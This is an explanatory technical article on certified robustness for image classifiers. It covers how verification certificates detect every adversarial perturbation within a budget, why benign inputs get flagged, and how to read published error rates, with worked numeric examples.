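# False alarms in provably robust classifiers: guaranteed detection of adversarial examples and the benign inputs it flags

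## Adversarial examples, certificates and flagged inputs

A provably robust classifier is a machine-learning model with a procedure for proving, one input at a time, that no change below a stated size could alter the model's answer. Researchers developed such classifiers mainly for images, after finding that alterations too small to see make ordinary neural networks err. The procedure can also serve as an alarm if the system withholds its answer whenever the proof fails. The alarm catches every attack within the stated size, but it also flags some unaltered inputs, which a human reviewer or a slower system must then handle.

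A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes a score for each possible class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the two highest scores. Inputs with a margin of zero form the decision boundary, and crossing it changes the prediction.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change a network's classification of every image they tried with alterations that people could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In detection, an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within a set limit so that a classifier that was right about the original is wrong about the altered version. An input that no attacker has altered is benign, even if the classifier gets it wrong.

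The attack budget, written ε, limits the size of the change an attacker can make, so its meaning depends on how that size is measured. One of the two most common measures is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. An ℓ∞ budget therefore lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph by moving each pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. OpenAI describes the photograph as a panda that the classifier then labels a "gibbon" with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that many small changes can add up to a large one. If a unit in the network adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, the attacker can choose the direction of each change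 so that the sum moves by ε·m·n, and n is very large for an image.

The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An attacker limited to a given ℓ2 distance can change many pixels slightly or a few pixels a lot. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) illustrate the scale in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. An ℓ2 distance of 1.0, measured on pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is enough to change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8 on the original scale of 0 to 255. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a label they chose, and got AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065.

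### Why detection came to need proofs

An obvious defence is to train a detector to spot altered inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten such detectors from seven recent papers. One was a second neural network that classified images as natural or altered. On MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, it caught 98% of attacks by an adversary who did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then added the detector's output to the attack's objective to find images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. This attack succeeded every time, with roughly 10% more distortion. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images of ten kinds of object, detectors of this type had to flag 40% of natural images to catch even 70% of attacks that did not take the detector into account. The hardest detector to defeat added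 randomness to the network and measured how much its answers varied. It withstood the first attack designed for it, but a second succeeded 98% of the time.

The pattern continued after 2017. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one kind of certified network, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe the same cycle for detectors and other defences without guarantees. Researchers propose a defence and show that it works against known attacks, and then a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakens it.

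An attack on a classifier may fail only because the attack is weak. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an image of a handwritten eight. A standard attack, run for 200 steps with 10 random restarts, found no change within ε = 0.1 that altered the network's prediction, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network label the image "two".

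### Certificates and verifiers

A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input. A verifier is the procedure that searches for certificates, and an input's certified radius is the largest distance for which the verifier can find one. A certificate does not show that the label is correct. As Brau and colleagues note, if the model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that the model gives the same wrong label throughout the neighbourhood.

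A verifier is sound if it never certifies falsely, and complete if it certifies every input that deserves a certificate. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that verifiers for large networks are rarely both because complete verification is NP-complete for the usual kind of network, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Approximation is also hard, since unless P = NP no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius. Most practical verifiers are therefore sound but incomplete. When one of them returns "not verified", either an adversarial example exists nearby or the verifier's bounds were too loose to rule one out, and the result alone does not show which.

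**Bound propagation** starts from the box of all inputs within ε and pushes it through the network layer by layer, keeping a lower and an upper limit for every number the network computes. Suppose a toy network has inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 and one hidden unit, h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Class A always scores 0.25 and class B scores h. On the unaltered input h is 0.1, so the network predicts A. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, x₁ lies in [0.55, 0.65] and x₂ in [0.35, 0.45], so the sum inside the ReLU lies in [0, 0.2]. The ReLU leaves this range unchanged, so h cannot reach 0.25 and the prediction is certified. With a budget of 0.1, the sum lies in [−0.1, 0.3], the ReLU turns this into [0, 0.3], and the certificate fails. The certified radius is 0.075, where the upper limit on h reaches 0.25. The limits are exact in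 this example but usually not in a deep network, because interval arithmetic lets every unit take its worst value at once, even where no single input could produce that combination. The method is useful because it needs little computation, about as much as two ordinary runs of the network according to Gowal and colleagues. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) uses a more refined version, which encloses each ReLU's bent graph in a triangle and bounds the worst case with linear programming.

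**Lipschitz bounds** limit how fast a network's scores can change. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d moves its list of scores by at most L·d. Under the ℓ2 norm, the margin can shrink by at most √2·L per unit of distance, so the prediction cannot flip within a radius of margin ÷ (√2·L). A large margin is therefore no proof of robustness unless L is known and small. Brau and colleagues plot one CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 that falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for most ordinary networks, but it is usually too large to be useful, so designers constrain the layers from the start. Computing a certificate then takes a single run of the network.

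**Randomized smoothing** builds a new classifier from an existing one. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the base classifier on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the base classifier gives that answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half, the smoothed answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distance is about 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the method works with very large networks. But sampling can only estimate p, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. In their 2019 experiments, Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of error, used 100,000 noisy copies per image, and needed 110 seconds to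 certify one photograph from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. A smoothed classifier can also abstain because the vote is too close to call. On ImageNet, this happened 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000, even when the classifier was only predicting a label and not certifying a radius.

### Scoring a test set and screening live inputs

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, distinguish two points at which a verifier can run. Offline certification happens before deployment, on a fixed test set. The evaluator has the true labels and can count the inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the verifier certifies as stable at radius ε. The remaining inputs give a provable upper bound on the error that any attacker limited to that radius could cause on the test set. At this stage, a missing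 certificate only lowers the classifier's score.

The true label is unknown at run time, so Wong and Kolter run the same test on the predicted label. If the verifier proves that the prediction holds everywhere within a check radius r, the system accepts the input and returns the prediction. Otherwise, it flags the input, which means it withholds the prediction and marks the input as possibly adversarial. (Papers also use "reject", "abstain" or "warn" for this.) The designer chooses r, which need not equal the attack budget ε. The fallback is whatever handles the flagged input. Lorenz and colleagues stress how much it depends on the application, since a spam filter can wait for a second opinion but obstacle detection in a moving car cannot.

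This second use creates false alarms. The run-time check flags attacked inputs, but it also flags benign inputs that lie near a decision boundary or for which the verifier's bounds are too loose. Wong and Kolter noted this when they proposed the method.

Some designs build the check into the network itself. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra output, ⊥, to a network with a known Lipschitz bound. The score of ⊥ is the highest that any rival class could reach, relative to the predicted class, after a worst-case change of size ε. When ⊥ has the highest score, the prediction has no certificate and the system declines to answer. This screening adds almost no computation, but the guarantee depends on the code being correct. Brau and colleagues report that a later formal verification project found exploitable errors in the reference implementation that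 could make a model appear certified on inputs where it was not.

### Four rates on ten inputs

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and the system around it requires a certificate at r = 0.10. The system receives ten benign photographs.

| Photo | True label | Prediction | Certified radius | Run-time decision | Correct and certified at 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 0.21 | accept | yes |
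| 2 | cat | cat | 0.16 | accept | yes |
| 3 | cat | cat | 0.13 | accept | yes |
| 4 | cat | cat | 0.08 | flag | no |
| 5 | cat | dog | 0.03 | flag | no |
| 6 | dog | dog | 0.25 | accept | yes |
| 7 | dog | dog | 0.18 | accept | yes |
| 8 | dog | dog | 0.11 | accept | yes |
| 9 | dog | dog | 0.06 | flag | no |
| 10 | dog | cat | 0.14 | accept | no |

The *benign flag rate* is the share of benign inputs that the system flags. These are photos 4, 5 and 9, or 30%. The flag on photo 5 does no harm, because it stops the system from returning a wrong answer. The *flagged-but-correct rate* is the share of benign inputs that the system flags even though the classifier is right. These are photos 4 and 9, or 20%. *Clean error* is the share of benign test inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not they are flagged. These are photos 5 and 10, or 20%. Photo 10 is the confidently wrong case,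 which has a valid certificate and is accepted by the system.

The *robust error bound* is the share of benign test inputs that are not both correctly labelled and certified at the stated radius. It covers photos 4, 5, 9 and 10, or 40%. Every input in it is either wrong or flagged-but-correct, and none is both, so

flagged-but-correct rate = robust error bound − clean error,

provided that the same verifier and radius apply throughout. Papers on certified classifiers routinely print the two quantities on the right and seldom the one on the left. For their MNIST network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, Wong and Kolter reported a clean error of 1.80% and a robust error bound of 5.82%. Run as a detector at that radius, it would have flagged 4.02% of unaltered digits despite labelling them correctly. The benign flag rate does not follow exactly from the two published figures, because they leave open how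 many of the misread digits also lacked a certificate. It must lie between 4.02% and 5.82%. Later in 2018 Gowal and colleagues brought the robust error bound on the same task down to 2.23%, using a different network and a slower, complete verifier, and with that combination neither flag rate could exceed 2.23%.

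## How a certificate detects every bounded attack

Wong and Kolter combined a verifier that can run on new inputs with a short proof that no attack within the budget can evade it. They released the method in 2017 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. The verifier applies only to ReLU networks, but the proof holds for any sound verifier.

### The reachable outputs and their convex enclosure

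The networks alternate ReLUs with linear steps, which multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and add constants. The last linear step produces the class scores. For a network f and an input x, Wong and Kolter consider every list of scores that an attacker could produce by changing each pixel by at most ε:

Z(x) = { f(x + Δ) : ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

They call this set the adversarial polytope. If the predicted class has the highest score everywhere in it, no change within the budget alters the prediction. The ReLUs make the set non-convex, so it can have dents, and finding its worst point can take exponentially long. The method therefore encloses it in a larger convex set, whose worst point is much easier to find. If the prediction holds everywhere in the larger set, it also holds everywhere in the smaller one. The reverse is not always true, because the worst point of the larger set may be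 a list of scores that no real input produces.

The enlargement happens at the ReLUs. Suppose the number ẑ that enters a ReLU lies between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u. If both limits are positive, the ReLU passes ẑ through unchanged, and if both are negative it outputs zero, so neither case needs an approximation. If the range includes zero, the graph of the ReLU has a bend in it, flat from ℓ to 0 and then rising to u. Wong and Kolter replace this bent line with the triangle above it. The output z may then take any value that satisfies

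z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The last condition is that the output lies on or below the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. All true outputs of the ReLU satisfy the three conditions, and so do some false ones.

Without the bends, all the conditions are linear, so finding the worst case becomes a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. For each rival class, the program minimises the predicted class's score minus the rival's score. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the prediction has a certificate.

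A toy network shows how the triangle gives a tighter bound than interval arithmetic. It has one input, x = 0.5, and two hidden units, a = ReLU(x − 0.5) and b = ReLU(0.5 − x). Class A always scores 0.12, and class B scores a + b, which is the distance of x from 0.5. With ε = 0.1, class B can score at most 0.1, so the prediction A is safe. Interval arithmetic cannot prove this because it bounds a and b separately. Each can reach 0.1, though never at the same x, so the resulting bound on B's score is 0.2. The triangles limit a to at most (x − 0.4)/2 and b to at most (0.6 − x)/2. These limits add up to 0.1 for every x, so A wins by at least 0.02 and the verifier can certify the prediction.

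The gain can be far larger in deeper networks. Wong and Kolter densely sampled the input space of a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 units to find the true range of its scores. At ε = 0.05, one score varied only between 1.81 and 1.85, and the convex enclosure matched this closely. A simpler method that let every unit vary independently within its own range put the same score between −11.68 and 13.47. The enclosure loosened as ε grew, because more ReLUs had ranges that included zero.

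### The bound from one backward pass

The linear program has a variable for every unit in the network, and the verifier would have to solve it once per rival class for every input. Wong and Kolter avoid this by using duality. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem whose admissible solutions all give values no higher than the original minimum. The verifier can therefore pick any admissible dual solution, without solving either problem, and use its value as a guaranteed lower limit on the margin. The limit is still valid if the solution is a poor one, but it is looser.

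The dual turns out to have the form of a network itself, almost identical to the one that computes gradients during training. The calculation starts at the output, with a weight of +1 on the rival's score and −1 on the predicted class's score, and carries these weights backwards:

- At a linear step, it multiplies them by the transpose of the weight matrix.
- At a ReLU whose range is entirely negative, it sets the weight to zero.
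- At a ReLU whose range is entirely positive, it leaves the weight alone.
- At a ReLU whose range includes zero, it multiplies the weight by u/(u − ℓ), which lies between 0 and 1.

The lower limit on the margin is then

J = −Σ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ − xᵀν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓ[ν]₊.

In this formula, ν stands for the weights at each layer, ν̂₁ for the weights that arrive at the input, and b for the constants in the linear steps. The first two terms give the margin the unaltered input would have if every uncertain ReLU multiplied its input by u/(u − ℓ). The third is the most an attacker could reduce that margin by moving every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers it. The last term sums over the uncertain ReLUs, counting only positive weights, and each ReLU it counts lowers the limit because its ℓ is negative. If the attack budget uses another norm, only the third term changes. Under ℓ2, for instance, it uses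 the Euclidean length of ν̂₁.

In the toy network, both hidden units start with a weight of 1, and the uncertain ReLUs halve each weight. The two halves then reach the input with opposite signs and cancel, so the attacker's term is zero. This leaves class A's constant score of 0.12, minus 0.1 × 0.5 for each of the two uncertain ReLUs. The result is 0.02, the same as from the linear program.

The calculation needs ℓ and u for every ReLU, and the same procedure supplies them. It bounds the units of the first hidden layer as if they were outputs, uses those bounds to bound the next layer, and so on. This step takes the most computation, since it needs a pass for every number in the input and another for every uncertain ReLU. In 2018, Wong and Kolter considered this completely infeasible for ImageNet. On MNIST, they could find the certified radius of an image by repeating the calculation for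 five or six values of ε.

Later verifiers tightened the same kind of bound. For an uncertain ReLU with a negative weight, any multiplier α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, and Wong and Kolter fixed it at u/(u − ℓ) for convenience. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a newer method, α-CROWN, instead adjusts each α by repeated gradient steps to make the bound as tight as it can, which requires extra passes. The verifier α,β-CROWN adds branch and bound. When a bound is too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as a ReLU being on or off, and bounds each case separately. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition that year. The rules penalized unsoundness heavily, deducting 150 points for an incorrect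 result and awarding 10 for a correct proof or counterexample.

### The proof for an unknown label

Wong and Kolter's first corollary states that, when the true label is known, a certificate proves that no attacker within the budget can make the classifier mislabel the input. Their second corollary covers the run-time test, which uses the predicted label. If the verifier proves that the prediction holds everywhere within ε of an input, that input is not an adversarial example with budget ε.

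To prove this, suppose that an attacker changes an original input x\* into x̃, at most ε away, and that the classifier gives the two different labels. Distance is symmetric, so x\* also lies within ε of x̃. A certificate of radius ε at x̃ would mean that every input within ε of x̃ has the same label as x̃, which is false because x\* has a different one. A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, so certification fails and the system flags x̃.

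The system detects the attack without seeing the original input. The proof does not depend on how the attacker found the change or how much the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner defeated earlier detectors by searching for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector, but no such image exists within the budget. A loose verifier is also safe, because it only fails to certify some inputs that are robust, so the system flags more inputs.

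The step from "x̃ is within ε of x\*" to "x\* is within ε of x̃" holds for every norm but not for every kind of attack. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give the example of an attacker who inserts words into a text. Getting back to the original requires deleting words, so a detector for insertions must certify that the label stays the same under deletions.

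Wong and Kolter write the condition for a certificate as J ≥ 0 but explain it as "greater than zero", and the difference matters when two classes tie. If class A in the toy network scored 0.10 instead of 0.12, J would be exactly zero. The two classes would then tie at x = 0.6, and software that resolved ties in favour of B would change its answer within the budget. A safe detector therefore requires a strictly positive J against every rival class.

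In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a certified detector at budget ε as one that rejects every altered input within ε of a clean one whenever the alteration changes the prediction. The definition puts no limit on how many clean inputs the detector rejects, so, as they point out, a detector that rejects everything satisfies it. Whether a certified detector is useful therefore depends on its benign flag rate, which the proof does not bound.

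### What the guarantee assumes

The classifier must label the original correctly. An input it gets wrong without any alteration, like photo 10 in the earlier table, is an ordinary error and may well have a certificate. The check still catches any alteration that changes the label, even from one wrong label to another.

The change must also stay within ε in the norm the verifier uses. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and security, works out what happens when the attacker uses a different norm. For an input of d numbers, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes up to about 0.009, just over two steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Covering eight steps would take an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius r covers every ℓ2 change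 up to r, without this loss.

Finally, the verifier must be sound for the network as it runs on a computer. Most verifiers model the network as computing with exact real numbers, but computers round. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that the order and precision of the arithmetic can change the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They used such differences to build networks that behave well in theory but badly on particular hardware or software. Every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks' outputs correctly.

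False certificates seem to pose little danger in networks that nobody has sabotaged. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for them using a Lipschitz certifier whose code had been formally proved correct. On three ordinary image classifiers, the search found false certificates at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, but none for any certified test image at the radii people use in practice. Murray then altered the weights of the MNIST classifier, adding huge constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were now false. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of sabotage made at least 370 certificates false, or 7.9% of those issued.

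A system that takes its weights from an untrusted supplier therefore needs a verifier that accounts for rounding. Murray built one by adding a limit on the rounding error to the margin that the check requires. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it rejected few valid ones except on CIFAR-10. Even experts have trouble with borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers of the verification competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the limits by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could in principle both count as correct. The organisers tightened the rule in 2026, but results very close to the boundary can still depend on how the software rounds.

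Some designers deliberately give up soundness to save computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the smoothing certificate with a test on a single noisy copy of the input. They tune the test on a sample of clean inputs so that, on average, at most a chosen share of all inputs both have their label flipped by an attacker and pass the test. The share of flipped inputs that pass can be much higher. With a limit of 5%, an ImageNet classifier and an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, the measured share of all inputs was 2.29%, and the certification step took one run of the network instead of 1,950. But the limit is an average over inputs, so a particular class can exceed it. It also assumes that the attacker does not choose which originals to alter, so an attacker who can pick vulnerable ones is no longer sure to be caught.

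Zhang and colleagues make a similar trade-off with Lipschitz bounds. A valid bound for the whole network gives full certified detection, but ordinary pretrained networks have no useful bound available, so they estimate the network's sensitivity near each input. On a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every tested attack within the budget, but only 62–82% of those attacks met the condition for a proof. For the rest, the evidence is only empirical, as it is for any uncertified detector that has passed its tests so far.

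### Certificates on wrong answers

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Cullen and colleagues object that papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest possible adversarial example, which assumes that the current label is right. Nobody can know that at run time. If the current input is itself an adversarial example, the nearest input with a different label may be one that the classifier gets right. Cullen and colleagues conclude that "adversarial examples can also be certified", that a certificate does not show whether anyone has attacked the input, and that only a missing certificate gives reliable information to act on.

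This is compatible with the proof above, even though the proof infers from a certificate that the input is not an adversarial example. Consider a classifier on the number line that labels positive numbers "cat" and negative numbers "dog". The verifier is perfect, so the certified radius of each input is its distance from the decision boundary at 0. The attack budget is 0.5, and the system checks at the same radius. All four inputs below are really cats.

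| Input | Label | Certified radius | Check at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original at 0.2 | cat | 0.2 | flag |
| The original, moved by 0.5 to −0.3 | dog | 0.3 | flag |
| The original, moved by 0.9 to −0.7 | dog | 0.7 | accept |
| Another cat, unaltered, at −0.6 | dog | 0.6 | accept |

The attacked input at −0.3 has a certificate, as Cullen and colleagues maintain. Its certified radius is even larger than the original's, so comparing the radii would point to the wrong input. But the system requires a certificate of radius 0.5, which would have to cover everything from −0.8 to 0.2. The original lies at the end of that range and has a different label, so the certificate fails and the system flags the attacked input.

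The same holds in any number of dimensions. The certified neighbourhoods of an original and its adversarial version cannot overlap, because an input in both would have two labels, so their radii add up to at most the size of the change. On the line, the radii 0.2 and 0.3 add up to exactly 0.5. An adversarial example within the budget can therefore have a certified radius of at most ε minus the radius of its original. This is why a check at half the budget can be enough when the original is sufficiently robust. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding rule for margins. Under ℓ2, the margin of the altered input is at most √2·L times the size of the change, minus the margin of the original.

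The disagreement depends on whether the system has committed to an attack budget. Cullen and colleagues concede that the label will remain constant if the attacker is known to stay within the certified distance. Under that assumption, a certificate at radius ε proves that no alteration within the budget has changed the label. The input may still have been altered, but an alteration that leaves the label unchanged does no harm. A missing certificate is weaker evidence, since the unaltered cat at 0.2 also lacks one. Without an assumed budget, their criticism holds, and a certified radius printed beside a prediction does not indicate whether the prediction is right.

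Their own extreme example shows that a certified prediction need not be correct. They imagine a smoothed classifier that gives every input the same class with probability 0.75. It certifies every input at a radius of about 0.67σ by the smoothing formula, but it is nearly useless as a classifier. No attacker can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, because its answer never changes. As a detector of adversarial examples, it therefore misses nothing and raises no false alarms. All of its errors are clean errors, which occur without an attack and which certificates were never meant to catch.

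Cullen and colleagues also warn that publishing certified radii helps attackers by showing them where not to look for adversarial examples. The guarantee still holds within the budget, because the proof already covers attackers who know everything about the system. But the published radii could save effort for an attacker willing to exceed the budget. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A screening system can do this easily, because it needs the radius only for its own decision. They respond to the argument that a partial defence is still better than none by warning that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections.

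### Changes larger than the budget

An attacker who exceeds the budget can escape detection, as the input at −0.7 in the table shows. The change of 0.9 moves it so far past the boundary that its entire neighbourhood has the wrong label, so the certificate is valid and the system accepts the input.

This can happen with real images, because a change that is large in a norm may still be hard for people to notice. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, and Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, both produced altered images that certified classifiers mislabelled and certified, in some cases with a larger radius than the original image had. Both groups stress that the certificates remain true, since the label is stable within the stated distance. The mistake is to treat a large radius as a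 sign that the label is correct.

A designer who fears larger changes can raise the check radius. On the line, a check radius of 0.9 would flag the input at −0.7, along with every unaltered input within 0.9 of the boundary.

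## Why benign inputs get flagged

An unaltered input can lack a certificate at the check radius for three reasons. The classifier may be wrong about the input, in which case the flag stops an error. The classifier may be right, but give a different label to some other input within the radius, so a certificate would be false. Or the classifier may be right and give the same label to every input within the radius, but the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it.

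A better verifier removes only the flags that come from loose bounds. If a real decision boundary runs too close to the input, the flag stays until someone retrains the classifier, shrinks the check radius, or accepts a weaker guarantee.

A misread input can still have a certificate, as photo 10 in the earlier table showed. Any input, misread or not, lacks a certificate only if a boundary is near or the bounds are loose. But misread inputs seem to lack one more often. Wong and Kolter computed the certified radius of every MNIST test digit and found that the misread digits tended to lie closer to the boundary. Some of the flags on benign inputs therefore catch inputs that the classifier misread.

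### Two neurons that cancel

The triangle bound was exact for the toy network in the previous section, but it is not exact for every network. Consider a network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x). The predicted class beats its only rival by

margin = b + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

where b is a positive constant. The two neurons cancel, so the margin is always b and no change of any size can alter the prediction. Suppose that the input is x = 0 and the check radius is 1, so that the verifier must cover every x from −1 to 1.

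Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron's output between 0 and 1, then combines the first neuron's lowest value with the second's highest. The resulting lower limit on the margin is b − 1, so the method certifies the prediction only if b exceeds 1.

The triangle relaxation keeps some of the connection between each neuron and x. The first neuron's output must be at least 0 and at least x, and the second neuron's output can be at most (x + 1)/2. The margin is therefore at least

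b + max(0, x) − (x + 1)/2.

This expression is smallest at x = 0, where it equals b − 0.5, so the triangle verifier certifies the prediction only if b exceeds 0.5. With b = 0.6, the interval verifier computes a lower limit of −0.4 and flags the input, while the triangle verifier computes 0.1 and certifies it. With b = 0.4, both verifiers flag the input, although it is just as safe as before.

For a check radius r, the interval bound is r below the true margin and the triangle bound is r/2 below it. With b = 0.6, the interval verifier therefore certifies a radius of 0.6 and the triangle verifier certifies 1.2, although the true radius is unlimited. The triangle bound's error comes entirely from the bend in the ReLU. At x = 2 with a check radius of 1, the neurons receive only positive numbers and pass them through unchanged, so the triangle verifier computes the true margin, b. Interval arithmetic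 still treats the two outputs as independent and gives b − 2.

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but contains more ReLUs whose ranges include zero. This makes the same property harder to prove. Ladner and colleagues report how verifiers did in the 2026 competition on 120 problems made from original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN proved 96 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 24. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses bound propagation without splitting the problem into cases, also found 24 counterexamples but proved only 28 properties, leaving 68 true properties unproved.

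### Flag rates in published results

As in the example with ten photographs, the share of inputs that are classified correctly but still flagged is the robust error bound minus the clean error. This subtraction is valid even though offline certification tests the true label and the run-time check tests the predicted one, because the two labels are the same whenever the classifier is right.

An attack can divide the flagged-but-correct images further. Wong and Kolter used projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's error, and brings the image back within the attack budget whenever a step leaves it. If PGD changes the label of a correctly classified image, a real boundary lies within the budget. PGD error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under this attack. Assuming that images misclassified at the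 start stay misclassified, PGD error minus clean error is the share of correctly classified images with a proven boundary nearby, measured as a fraction of all images. The robust error bound minus PGD error is the share left unresolved, where PGD did not change the label and the verifier could not certify the image.

The table shows both subtractions applied to the results that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, HAR contains smartphone sensor readings of human activities, and SVHN contains street-level photographs of house numbers. All rates are percentages of the test set.

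| Task and training | ε | Clean error | PGD error | Robust error bound | Flagged but correct | Boundary proven | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, robust | 0.1 | 1.80 | 4.11 | 5.82 | 4.02 | 2.31 | 1.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust | 0.1 | 21.73 | 31.63 | 34.53 | 12.80 | 9.90 | 2.90 |
| HAR, robust | 0.05 | 7.80 | 21.52 | 21.90 | 14.10 | 13.72 | 0.38 |
| SVHN, robust | 0.01 | 20.38 | 33.74 | 40.67 | 20.29 | 13.36 | 6.93 |
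| MNIST, standard | 0.1 | 1.07 | 81.68 | 100 | 98.93 | 80.61 | 18.32 |

In all four robustly trained models, most of the flagged inputs that the model classifies correctly have a real decision boundary within the perturbation budget, so even a perfect verifier would flag them. The proportion is lowest on MNIST (57%) and highest on HAR (97%). The HAR network has a single hidden layer, and Wong and Kolter found that their bound stayed tight on it even at larger budgets.

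The SVHN model has the highest rate of the four, although its budget is a tenth of the MNIST budget. It would flag about a quarter of the house numbers it classifies correctly. The table above uses figures from the paper's summary table, but the paper's text reports a robust error bound of 42.09% and a PGD error of 34.52%. With the text's figures and the same clean error, the flagged-but-correct rate would be 21.71%, of which 14.14 points are proven boundary cases and 7.57 are unresolved.

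When clean error is high, the benign flag rate is much less certain than the flagged-but-correct rate. On Fashion-MNIST, it could be from 12.80%, if every misclassified image had a certificate, to 34.53%, if none did.

The standard MNIST model is the most accurate in the table, but it is useless as a detector at this radius because the verifier certifies no digits. This is mainly because the model's predictions are easy to change, rather than because the verifier's bounds are loose. PGD changed the label of 80.61% of all test digits after the model had classified them correctly, so even a perfect verifier would flag at least that many. Wong and Kolter could certify this model's correctly classified digits only up to a distance of about 0.007, compared with about 0.1 after robust training.

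### What the unresolved inputs are

An unresolved input is either safe, but the bound is too loose to prove it, or close to a decision boundary that the attack failed to find. Weaker attacks leave more inputs unresolved. On the standard MNIST model, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues produced an error of 50.01%, so it would have left 49.99% of inputs unresolved, compared with 18.32% for PGD. The choice of attack mattered less on the robust MNIST model, where the one-step attack produced an error of 3.93% and PGD 4.11%.

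Comparisons with exact results suggest that good attacks come close to finding the nearest adversarial examples on small networks. Marro's thesis, *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (2022), used an exact solver to find these examples for about 2,200 MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, across six small network designs, each trained in three ways. A combination of heuristic attacks overestimated the distance to the decision boundary by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. If PGD did about as well on Wong and Kolter's networks, the boundaries it missed would mostly lie just inside the budget, and loose bounds would explain much of the unresolved share. But PGD alone may do worse than the combination.

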